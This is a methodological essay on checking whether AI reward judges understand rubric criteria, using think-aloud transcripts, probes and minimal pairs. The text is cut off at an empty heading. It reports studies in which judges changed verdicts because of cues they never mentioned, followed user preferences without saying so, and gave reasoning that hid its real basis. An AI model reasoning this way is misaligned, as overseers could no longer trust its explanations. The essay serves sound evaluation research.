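The entry about an infection is the most informative. The response never mentions an infection, so the judge supplied the missing reason itself and credited the response with it. This suggests that the judge treats "explains why" as satisfied whenever a reader could work out the reason. *C2-Faith* (2026) found a similar tendency in another task, where AI judges consistently overestimated how complete a chain of reasoning was after the researchers deleted steps from it.

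One transcript could reflect a slip, so the tester counts how often the pattern recurs. Suppose eight of the 20 clear fails give no reason for seeking care. If the judge passes six of those eight and supplies the missing reason itself in five of the six transcripts, the pattern is unlikely to be a slip.

At least two people need to code the verbal reports independently, because listeners often disagree about what a report shows. Conrad and Blair had eight interviewers conduct 40 cognitive interviews about a questionnaire with 49 main questions, and four coders listened to the recordings. When an interviewer and a coder judged whether the same report revealed a problem, their average kappa was only 0.31 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). At least one coder found a problem 0.42 times per question, at least two agreed on one only 0.09 times per question, and all four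 almost never agreed on one.

Agreement was higher (0.38 compared with 0.24) when interviewers asked follow-up questions only after the respondent had shown some sign of difficulty. The two groups of interviewers also differed in experience, so this restriction may not explain the whole gap. In *Verbal Reports Are Data!*, Conrad, Blair and Tracy report higher agreement, with a kappa of about 0.7, among junior staff who sorted problems into a fixed set of categories.

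Two of Conrad and Blair's recommendations carry over directly. Coders should start only after all the transcripts have been collected, so that an early impression does not influence which further transcripts the tester seeks out. Each problem should also get exactly one code, so that nobody counts it twice. In the invented transcript, for example, the inferred infection goes only under evidence.

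If a tester uses a language model to code thousands of transcripts, people should also code a sample by hand and compare the results. *C2-Faith* found that models can overlook missing steps, and a model that does this would also overlook skipped requirements.

Hesitation is of little use in checking a judge, though interviewers rely on it. Conrad, Blair and Tracy list long silences, "um" and changed answers as signs that a question is causing trouble, but models rarely produce anything comparable. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to continue the think-alouds of ten students solving chemistry problems. Where a student had said only "Two atoms", the model produced a full multi-step solution. Its text was longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before. The model was imitating students rather than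 reporting on its own task, but a judge's transcript is likely to be just as fluent, so a confident tone is not evidence that the judge found the criterion clear.

### What people can and cannot report

The theory behind thinking aloud comes from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. They held that people can report only what they are aware of, which is mostly what is in their working memory. Conrad, Blair and Tracy illustrate this with someone lost in Paris and looking for the Louvre. That person could describe spotting the Eiffel Tower, finding it on the map and planning a route, but not how they recognised the tower.

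Answering some survey questions is like recognising the tower. A woman asked whether she has ever had an allergic reaction to a medicine may know that she hasn't without deliberately searching her memory, and so have no steps to report. Her silence gives the interviewer no data about how she understood the question. Conrad, Blair and Tracy stress that it does not mean the question is free of problems.

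People may also report reasons that had little to do with their answer. In experiments that Conrad, Blair and Tracy cite, voters' preferences depended largely on how much they had seen of a candidate and on their parents' party. Most voters are probably unaware of these influences, but they can readily give other reasons when asked.

Thinking aloud can also change how people think. Ericsson and Simon concluded from a review of many studies that it may slow people down but does not otherwise affect their performance, provided that the task is mainly verbal and people only report their thoughts without explaining them. But other researchers found that thinking aloud made people worse at mental arithmetic and better at a gambling task. In another study, people rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who only rated them agreed closely with experts, while those who first wrote down reasons for their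 preferences showed little agreement. The jam study falls outside Ericsson and Simon's conditions because participants had to explain their preferences, but of these experiments it is the closest to a judge's work, which is to evaluate something and give reasons.

The theory does not carry over directly to AI judges because it depends on human working memory, and we have no equally well-supported account of which parts of a language model's computation appear in its text. But both warnings still apply. A judge may leave out what determined its verdict, and asking for its reasoning may change the verdict.

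### Comparing verdicts with and without reasoning

Asking a judge to reason before it scores can change its verdicts substantially. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their tests, the judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so the right answer was a tie. Judges that gave a direct verdict with a brief explanation almost never declared a tie. When prompted to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, they declared ties in about 71% to 84% of cases. A stricter procedure, in which they first wrote notes with quotations and then scored using only those notes, raised the figure to between 82% and 94%.

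More reasoning did not always make the judges more reliable, and how the tester asks for it can matter as much as whether the tester asks. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts shifted towards the longer summary by 9 to 14 percentage points under the four-part assessment, by 4 to 11 points when judges gave direct verdicts, and by at most 2 points with the locked notes.

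Stronger judges may be less affected by whether they explain their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to omit their usual explanation before a verdict. Most became less consistent, and on a harder set of comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent. A few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly on that set. The study measured consistency, so it does not show whether the verdicts moved closer to what a criterion's author intended.

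More reasoning may also fail to correct a misreading that judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested Jev, which, like Decider, returns only probabilities. On the graded scales, three language-model judges that reason before answering repeated Jev's most confident wrong answers in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), although independent errors would have matched only about half the time. At high reasoning effort, the figure was 97.2%. Gaps in the criteria, habits learned in training or disagreement among the human raters could all contribute to these errors.

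A tester who adds a request for reasoning should therefore also score the same responses twice with the training prompt, to separate the request's effect from chance variation. In the invented test, two runs of the training prompt give different verdicts on 3 of the 60 responses. With the think-aloud request added, 11 verdicts differ from the first run, and 9 of those change from fail to pass. The request has apparently made the judge more lenient, so the transcripts don't describe the judge as it will behave in training. The tester can still use them to find ideas, but should test each idea with the original prompt.

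If the verdicts match, the transcripts are more relevant. But a match doesn't prove that the judge reached the verdict in the same way, because different reasons can lead to the same verdict.

### The same verdict for different reasons

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, examined how often this happens in medicine. They asked AI judges whether chatbot answers to patients' questions left out important information. Some came from MedExpert, which has 540 answers to questions written by clinicians, who also noted what each answer omitted and how serious the omission was. The rest came from 1,281 conversations in HealthBench, a larger benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Each used several rubrics, ranging from a three-point scale to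 a checklist.

A judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete in 8,725 cases. The judge identified the same main concern as the clinician in only 24.6% of these. Their concerns partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. The comparison favoured the judges in one respect, because it did not penalise them for listing extra omissions.

One question was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge also called the answer incomplete, but because it did not explain when to stop exercising and which conditions make lifting unsafe. Anyone who compared only the verdicts would have counted this as agreement.

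The 24.6% is not a general estimate for AI judges. These judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones, so many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidental. One of the judges, GPT-5 Mini, also compared the judges' reasons, guided by examples that two of the researchers had labelled. For HealthBench, the clinicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided which of them an answer met. "Completeness" is also a very broad requirement, so it allows many more reasons for a verdict than a criterion about a single warning does.

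Narrower criteria seem to produce closer agreement. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked a judge, GPT-OSS-20B, on 664 rubric items from training runs. Its verdicts matched those of two of the researchers on 89.3% of the items. When the judge and the researchers both named the step of the response that an item concerned, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. Choosing the same step makes a completely different reading of the criterion less likely, though they could still disagree about what it means.

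DeLucia and colleagues examined cases where the judge called an answer complete and the clinician did not. The most common problem was that the judge showed no awareness of the missing information, which accounted for 49% to 77% of these cases, depending on the rubric. In another category, the judge accepted a generic referral as if it dealt with the specific concern, which is very close to accepting "see a doctor if it gets worse".

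### A literal reading of "faithfulness"

Explanations can also suggest what a judge takes a particular word to mean. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored them on several criteria, and trained raters scored 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

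One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. The raters gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5 overall. The judge gave it 2 for faithfulness, explaining that it added information "not explicitly stated". Han and colleagues found the same pattern in other excerpts and concluded that the judge understood faithfulness as literal closeness to the text, while the raters valued reasonable inferences about what a speaker meant.

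The explanations also showed how the judge understood coherence. It gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the top score, typically because they contained no contradictions. The raters expected more than that, so the judge's coherence scores barely distinguished good interpretations from poor ones.

But the literal reading does not explain every verdict. Another speaker had said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. A strictly literal judge should have rejected this, because the quoted words don't mention extensive experience, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 5 out of 5 and called it faithful to the speaker's statement. Han and colleagues suggest that the judge rewarded an overlap in topic. "Not explicitly stated" may also have been a convenient reason for a low score rather than a rule the judge applied consistently.

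The definition of faithfulness given to the judge also required responses to be grounded in the context, without unsupported information. A literal reading of that wording is defensible, and the criterion may have been the wrong one for judging interpretations. Determining whether the judge misread the criterion or the author miswrote it requires the author's record as well as the transcript.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the real basis

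Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. (The criterion in the interview study uses the word in a different sense.) *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may construct a justification after settling on an answer, write text that aids its computation without describing it, or use the text to carry information in a hidden code. The same report finds that no leading AI developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so a tester generally can't look up how far to trust a given judge's reasoning.

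A common test is to add something irrelevant to the prompt, check whether it changes the verdict, and look for any mention of it in the reasons. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges, all released by 2025. Each judge compared pairs of texts, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then the researchers swapped the labels. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on answers to factual questions, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. Neither judge ever mentioned the dates in its reasons.

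Two of the other judges, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on the factual questions, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. On creative writing they almost never mentioned the dates, though the labels still affected their choices. The judges gave only a short reason, which the output format listed after the choice, so longer reasoning before the choice might have revealed more.

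Tapwal and colleagues looked for explanations that changed when the verdict did not. They attached misleading labels about who had written each summary and selected the cases where the judge kept its original verdict. The summaries themselves had not changed, so a faithful explanation should have stayed much the same. Instead, the explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That figure is hard to interpret. Under the paper's formula, two unrelated texts would typically score about 0.5, and the same measure gave only 0.08 to 0.28 in the paper's tests with padded or more confident wording. It is easier to interpret how often an explanation's wording leaned towards the misleading label, which was about 43% of the time for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and at most about 10% for the other three judges. The study covered only summaries and reports no confidence intervals.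 It shows that small judges can rewrite their reasons to suit a label, but not how often judges currently used in training do so.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested newer models that reason at length before they answer. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people can reasonably differ, along with material indicating which side the user preferred. The material either stated the preference or implied it, for example through emails, and appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

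All 15 models recorded the decision most often when the user's message stated the preference outright, and least often when they had to infer it from a tool's output. Instructing the models to attribute relevant information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two cases in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the models also more often followed a preference in the user's message without saying so.

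Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna read the conversations and estimate how far each answer had been adapted to a preference. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer helped it detect this adaptation only slightly better when the preference was in the user's message, and gave no measurable improvement when the preference came from a tool. The reasoning helped a weaker reader, GPT-4o mini, slightly in every condition.

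These models were answering questions, not grading responses, so the rates do not apply directly to judges. The pattern is still a concern because a misreading often comes from something even less visible than an inferred preference. If a judge associates "urgent care" with walk-in clinics, that association comes from its training, not the prompt, and its reasoning may well not mention it.

Reasoning that comes before a verdict can still be part of its cause, even if it is not the whole cause. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning and found that this changed the final answers, although the models tended not to report the influence when asked afterwards.

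A stated reason becomes more credible if it predicts further verdicts. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor in the input that the model cited as decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The inferred infection in the invented transcript could be tested this way. If the judge accepts unstated reasons that a reader could work out, it should pass a response that names red streaks and same-day care in person but gives no reason, and it should fail a similar response about a sign whose danger is hard to guess. Until constructed cases like these confirm the pattern, the tester has found only a possible misreading.

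Transcripts that show no sign of a misreading support a much weaker conclusion. If none of the 60 transcripts mentions walk-in clinics, the judge may understand "urgent care" as the author does, or it may be looking for a clinic without writing this down. The tester has no data on the point, as with the woman who simply knew she had no allergies, so "urgent care" stays on the list of terms to test.

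## Asking the judge to restate the criterion and answer probes

If the transcripts never show what the judge takes "urgent care" to mean, the tester has to ask. Survey interviewers use probes for this, and many of their questions work on a judge with small changes.

### A script of probes

Willis lists six kinds of probe. One, the recall probe, asks how a person remembers something, such as having been to the doctor five times. It has no real counterpart for a judge, because the judge has the whole response in its prompt. The table adapts the other five to the urgent-care criterion, "The response tells the user when to seek urgent care and explains why."

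| Type of probe | Question to the judge | An answer that suggests a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "In your own words, what must a response contain to meet this criterion? Avoid the phrases 'urgent care' and 'explains why'." | It leaves out the warning sign |
| Comprehension | "What does a response have to say in order to explain why?" | "It has to give a reason of some kind" |
| Confidence | "If you scored this response ten times, how often would you return this verdict?" | "Six times", for a response that clearly fails |
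| Specific | "Which words in the response explain why the user should seek care?" | A quotation that contains no explanation |
| General | "How did you arrive at this verdict?" | It mentions the response's tone |

The paraphrasing probe bans the criterion's own phrases because a judge could otherwise repeat the text and appear to understand it.

A tester can check the confidence probe by having the judge score the response ten times. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* uses a similar task, in which a model reports on its own repeated answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which predictors trained on several models' past answers forecast a model's correctness about as well as predictors made for that model alone. This suggests that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, which is a reason to expect poor results on the probe.

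The specific probe can cover the criterion one requirement at a time. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, recommends a similar method for models that label texts in social science. It splits a concept into components, requires a passage from the text as evidence for each one, and combines the results by a stated rule. For the urgent-care criterion, the judge would quote the warning sign, the advice to get same-day care in person, and the explanation. If the judge had supplied the explanation itself, it would have no passage to quote for that requirement.

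In another specific probe, the tester asks the judge to edit a response so that its verdict would flip, changing as few words as possible. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a task of this kind. The tester then has the judge score the edited response in a new conversation to check whether the verdict flips. For example, the judge might claim that adding "red streaks" would turn a fail into a pass.

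Finally, the tester can ask what the judge would need to know to be sure of its verdict. The answer can reveal a choice between interpretations that the verdict hides, which is the problem *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes. For example, if the judge asks whether a nurse helpline counts as urgent care, that suggests the author left something out of the criterion, rather than that the judge misread it. But a model can always come up with another question, so the tester should supply the missing fact, have the judge score the response again, and give the question little weight if the verdict stays the same.

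### When to ask, and who asks

Interviewers usually probe right after an answer, before the person forgets, but Willis notes that probes can wait until the end if people will fill in the questionnaire alone or if the questionnaire is nearly final. Forgetting is less of a concern with a judge because the response and the verdict stay in its prompt, but everything in the prompt can affect what the judge writes next.

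Before the judge scores any responses, the tester can show it only the criterion and ask for a restatement. The judge has not yet given a verdict, so the restatement can't be an attempt to justify one. The tester should do this in a separate conversation, because a restatement left in the scoring prompt could act as an extra instruction.

Pita gives an example of how much changing the prompt can matter. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each of several moral values, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as concerning authority. In another study, researchers showed GPT-4 all the values at once, and it used the authority label far too often. Only 13% to 19% of its authority labels were correct.

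A tester can probe the judge during scoring by adding a question to the scoring prompt, but must then compare the verdicts with those from ordinary runs, as with a think-aloud request. Probing after scoring doesn't change the verdict, but the judge has that verdict in its context and may simply justify it.

A tester can also copy the conversation when the judge gives its verdict and ask one probe in each copy, so the judge's answer to one probe can't influence its answer to another. For the 60 invented responses, asking the four probes other than the paraphrase takes 240 short calls.

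Willis distinguishes scripted probes, which researchers write in advance, from spontaneous ones, which an interviewer thinks of during the conversation, and suggests that the best interviews may combine them. Scripted probes make the answers comparable, while spontaneous ones can follow up on unexpected remarks, such as a judge's passing mention of "the nearest centre". If a spontaneous probe reveals a possible misreading, the tester can add that probe to the script and ask it about all 60 responses.

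A second language model could conduct the interviews. Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, built such a system with GPT-4o to pretest surveys. One copy of the model played the interviewer and asked follow-up questions in the style of a cognitive interview. Other copies played respondents with invented biographies, and another read the transcripts and listed problems. In a trial, the system found problems in five of 13 questions taken from an earlier pretest.

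Adhikari and colleagues still concluded that language models were lacking at pretesting. A model's suggested repair can change what a statement claims. For example, one model reworded a statement that the US Congress acts in citizens' best interests to say that Congress consistently puts those interests above political agendas.

An AI judge is a more suitable interview subject than a simulated person, because it is the actual respondent. The interviewing model should not see the author's record, since its questions could give away the intended meaning. Its spontaneous probes should follow up only on something the judge has written.

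### Marking a restatement

The author compares the restatement with the written record and marks each requirement as kept, lost or changed. Anything in the restatement that the record does not require counts as added.

Suppose the team is considering a small model as its judge, and the model restates the criterion as "The response should calmly tell the user to go to a walk-in clinic if things get worse, and say what the problem could be."

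| Part of the restatement | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "say what the problem could be" | Kept | The response must explain what the sign could indicate |
| "if things get worse" | Lost | The restatement no longer requires a specific warning sign |
| "go to a walk-in clinic" | Changed | The author means any same-day care in person |
| "calmly" | Added | Tone is irrelevant |

The judge the team plans to use does much better. It writes: "The response must name a specific warning sign, tell the user to see someone in person the same day if it appears, and say what the sign could mean." The author marks all three requirements as kept and finds nothing added.

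The tester then uses the comprehension probe to ask what a response has to say to explain why. The judge answers, "Naming the symptom is enough. Anyone who reads about red streaks will understand that something is wrong." This contradicts the judge's restatement but fits the think-aloud transcripts, in which the judge credited responses with reasons they did not contain.

A single restatement is a small sample. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that models stated for grid puzzles. In repeated runs, 56% to 60% of the stated rules were intended, and 19% to 36% were correct but unintended. Rules were classified the same way in all three passes only a little over half the time. A tester could therefore collect ten restatements and count how many include each requirement.

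People should do the marking, or at least check it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) finds that models can detect when a term appears in the wrong context, but do not reliably judge definitions when the context is right. They had trouble detecting incomplete definitions and rejected some correct ones because of made-up connections. A model with these weaknesses could easily overlook a missing requirement.

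### Leading probes and false alarms

A tester who suspects the judge accepts unstated reasons might ask, "Did you count naming the symptom as an explanation?" This probe is leading because it proposes one reading and invites the judge to confirm it. Willis recommends listing all the reasonable possibilities instead. For example, the tester could ask whether the response had to name the symptom, say what it could indicate, or do both. An open question, such as the comprehension probe in the script, doesn't suggest an answer.

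Even non-leading probes can produce misleading results. Conrad and Blair (2009), in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, found that when interviewers probed beyond what a respondent had said, they tended to see a problem where most independent listeners did not, which the paper calls a false alarm. The listeners were more consistent about which questions most needed repair than about individual remarks. Similarly, a pattern across many of a judge's answers deserves more trust than any one answer.

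*Inside the Black Box*, by Garas, Blair and Conrad, examined 20 interviews by four experienced interviewers. The interviewers most often probed about meaning, but only 26 of 257 such exchanges (10.1%) led the respondent to describe a specific problem. The researchers also checked how convincing respondents' descriptions of problems were. At least one of four independent listeners agreed that there was a problem in 23 of 29 cases where the interviewer had been following up on a sign of difficulty, and in 14 of 26 cases where there had been no such sign.

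In one interview, a man readily answered that getting AIDS was an extremely serious threat to a person's health. When the interviewer asked what he thought the question meant, he said he was "kind of confused" and that it might depend on the person's size. The interviewer then suggested an interpretation, and he said "Mmhm" in agreement.

*Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of leading probes. The researchers randomly assigned people to two kinds of interview about a draft health questionnaire, and analysed 67 of the interviews. Interviewers used directive probes in 41, proposing a deliberately unlikely interpretation of each question, and non-directive probes in the other 26, asking how the respondent had understood each question.

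One question asked how important it was that people are judged by their own actions, not their relatives' actions. The directive probe asked whether the respondent had thought mainly about judgments by strangers. The non-directive probe asked who the respondent had pictured doing the judging.

| Respondent's answer to the probe | Directive (n = 41) | Non-directive (n = 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
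| The unlikely interpretation and another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| A different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| A plain "no" | 41.6% | Not applicable |

When the interviewer had suggested the unlikely interpretation, people were four times as likely to give it alone. If we include people who also gave another interpretation, the ratio falls to about two (45.2% against 22.8%). Confirming a suggestion is also easier than recalling an interpretation unaided, although Conrad and colleagues think people had too little time to forget. With directive probes, respondents without a bachelor's degree accepted the suggestion 53% of the time, compared with 31% for those with one.

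Language models might be even more inclined to agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on AI judges, so the evidence is indirect. Gema and colleagues found that models' answers sometimes followed a preference the user had expressed. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had models grade their own answers, and added deliberately incorrect ones because a sycophantic model might approve everything. Neither study shows how often a judge would confirm a false account of its own reading.

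A tester can measure this by copying the 2025 design. After each of the 60 verdicts, the tester asks a copy of the judge whether it took the criterion to apply only to children. A "yes" is almost certainly a false alarm. If the judge often answers yes, its agreement with a more plausible suggestion is weak evidence that it read the criterion that way.

The tester can also continue two copies of the same conversation, suggesting in one that naming the symptom was enough and in the other that it was not. If the judge agrees both times, neither answer is useful evidence of how it understands the criterion. The judge's surprising answer in the invented case is less likely to be mere agreement with a suggestion, because the probe was open-ended and followed up on a pattern in the transcripts.

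### Why a correct restatement is weak evidence

Interviewers reasonably take a good paraphrase as a sign that a person has understood. Mancoridis and colleagues examined whether the same inference works for language models. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A *keystone set* *S* is a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. For every interpretation *f* that a person might hold,

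$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers everything in *S* correctly but its *f* still differs from *f*\*. For a reward judge, *f*\* is the author's intended meaning and *f* is the judge's reading. A tester who accepts a good restatement as proof of understanding is treating the restatement as a keystone.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

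| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Write an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing scores 1. This task is the closest to judging. In one example from the study, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to produce a rhyme, but seemed to recognise the failure when asked.

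The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study needed a human comparison group. It objects to the use of Reddit posts as examples of psychological biases, although behavioural scientists labelled those examples. It also objects to the doubling of failure rates and halves all three, but the study describes doubling only for tasks where guessing would be right half the time.

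The missing comparison group seriously weakens the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not. It matters less for testing a judge, because the tester needs to know whether a model that defines a term correctly will also apply it correctly, and these models often did not. Later answers were only modestly better when the test required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition.

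Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it fitted the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, but GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. A tester can adapt this by having the judge write one response that meets the criterion and one that does not, then score each in a new conversation. The criterion's author should judge both responses too, because a judge can agree with itself and still misunderstand the criterion.

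All seven models in the main test are now old, and no direct replication with current models seems to exist. Later work on related tasks gives mixed results. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests how models apply written rules. Every leading model was right on all 43 scenarios in one set, but on 20 scenarios designed to be harder, Claude Opus 4.7 made two errors, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one each. Some of the paper's earlier results changed when the researchers reran the same prompts six weeks later, so a tester should repeat the probes if the judge's version or settings change.

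*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) finds a much larger gap in a different task. On SimpleToM, a benchmark about what characters in short stories know, models were 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points less accurate at using that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour than at answering explicit questions about it. The researchers could recover part of the lost accuracy, so the models did not entirely lack the ability.

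A judge may also apply a rule well in familiar cases but badly in unusual ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. This is a reason to probe the judge about oddly worded responses from the policy as well as typical health advice.

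### Recalling a definition and applying it

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith tested models' ability to recall a definition separately from their ability to apply it. They gave models a codebook with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, followed by one of its definitions word for word, and asked for the matching label. A similar test used examples from the codebook. Three of four small open-weight models from 2024 did well on both tests.

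Halterman and Keith tested two of the three models further, and both did poorly when they had to apply the definitions. In one test, the researchers added a rule to the codebook that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. They tested each model on all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document, and it passed only if it got all four right. In another test, they swapped the labels attached to the definitions, and performance fell because the models relied partly on the labels' usual meanings.

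In a similar case, a model applying a codebook for party manifestos gave a pro-welfare label to a statement supporting more education funding, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category. The models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a current judge may do much better. For a long rubric, the recall test is still an easy first check that the judge can find each criterion. The tester can quote one criterion and ask for its number.

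### Whether models can describe their own rules

The judge's claim that naming the symptom is enough is useful only if it describes how the judge actually scores. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that a plausible explanation may not describe what the model actually does. Experiments conflict on whether models have any special knowledge of themselves.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open-weight models on pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. They first measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

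$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

Song and colleagues then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. Asking the model and comparing its probabilities both usually identified the grammatical sentence, but the two methods agreed only weakly (kappa of about 0.25). If models could examine their own knowledge, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's probabilities. They found no such advantage. A judge's account of a criterion may similarly reflect what models generally know about the words rather than the rule behind its own verdicts.

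Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, obtained better results on a task closer to scoring. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 hypothetical characters between pairs of options, such as condos or refrigerators. Each character had a randomly assigned weight between −100 and 100 for each of the options' five attributes, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

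The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The answers of the original models, which lacked this training, correlated with those estimated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge does not explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

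This is good evidence that models can report something about their decision rules. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the weights, so a report can easily be wrong about any one attribute. An ordinary judge also has not had the additional training.

A model's explanations can also help others predict what it will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that both people and AI judges predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions more accurately when they could read its explanations. How much they improved depended heavily on how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for prediction than explanations of the same answers by models from other families, even when those other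 models were stronger.

A tester can therefore treat a judge's account of a criterion as a prediction about its verdicts. In the invented case, the author's record already includes this response: "If red streaks appear, go to a clinic that day, to be on the safe side." Based on the restatement, the judge should fail the response because it does not say what the streaks could indicate, but based on the answer to the comprehension probe, the judge should pass it.

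## Testing the judge on cases where the right verdict is known

Scoring the response that ends "to be on the safe side" shows whether the restatement or the answer to the probe predicts the judge's verdict, but only in that one case. To learn what rule the judge generally follows, the tester needs many cases in which a change of meaning should change the verdict. The tester can create these cases by changing either the response or the criterion while keeping the other fixed.

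### Building minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two responses that differ in only one respect, where one should pass and the other should fail. For the urgent-care criterion, the tester starts with a response that meets all three requirements in the author's record: "If red streaks run up your arm, see a doctor in person today, because the infection may be spreading." The tester then changes only the words that meet one of the requirements.

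| Requirement | Response that should fail |
|---|---|
| Reason | "If red streaks run up your arm, see a doctor in person today, and take a list of your medicines." |
| Same-day care in person | "If red streaks run up your arm, see a doctor in person this week, because the infection may be spreading." |
| Warning sign | "If your arm stops looking normal, see a doctor in person today, because the infection may be spreading." |

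The new words are about as long as the old ones, so the judge can't tell the responses apart by length. The tester puts sentences like these into full answers about different health problems, some of which the policy wrote.

To confirm the intended verdicts, the tester shuffles the responses, and the author marks each one without knowing which the tester meant to fail or what the judge decided. If the author disagrees with an intended verdict, the tester rewrites or drops the pair.

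This step catches many faulty pairs. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit scientific claims to overstate the evidence, for example by deleting "may" from a claim that a method may improve performance. Three annotators then judged the pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and a majority confirmed the intended change in only 246 of 288 cases.

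Edits meant to preserve meaning caused more trouble. To lengthen sentences, the model added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Most annotators saw a change of meaning in 67.4% of the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences. Three revisions of the instructions did not solve the problem, but a program that rejected sentences containing such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

A second language model is a poor substitute for the criterion's author. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of sentences that test models' grammar, using two datasets with individual human judgments. The model that checks the pairs and the model under test may choose the same sentences, so the check tends to remove the pairs the tested model would get wrong.

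### Results for the invented example

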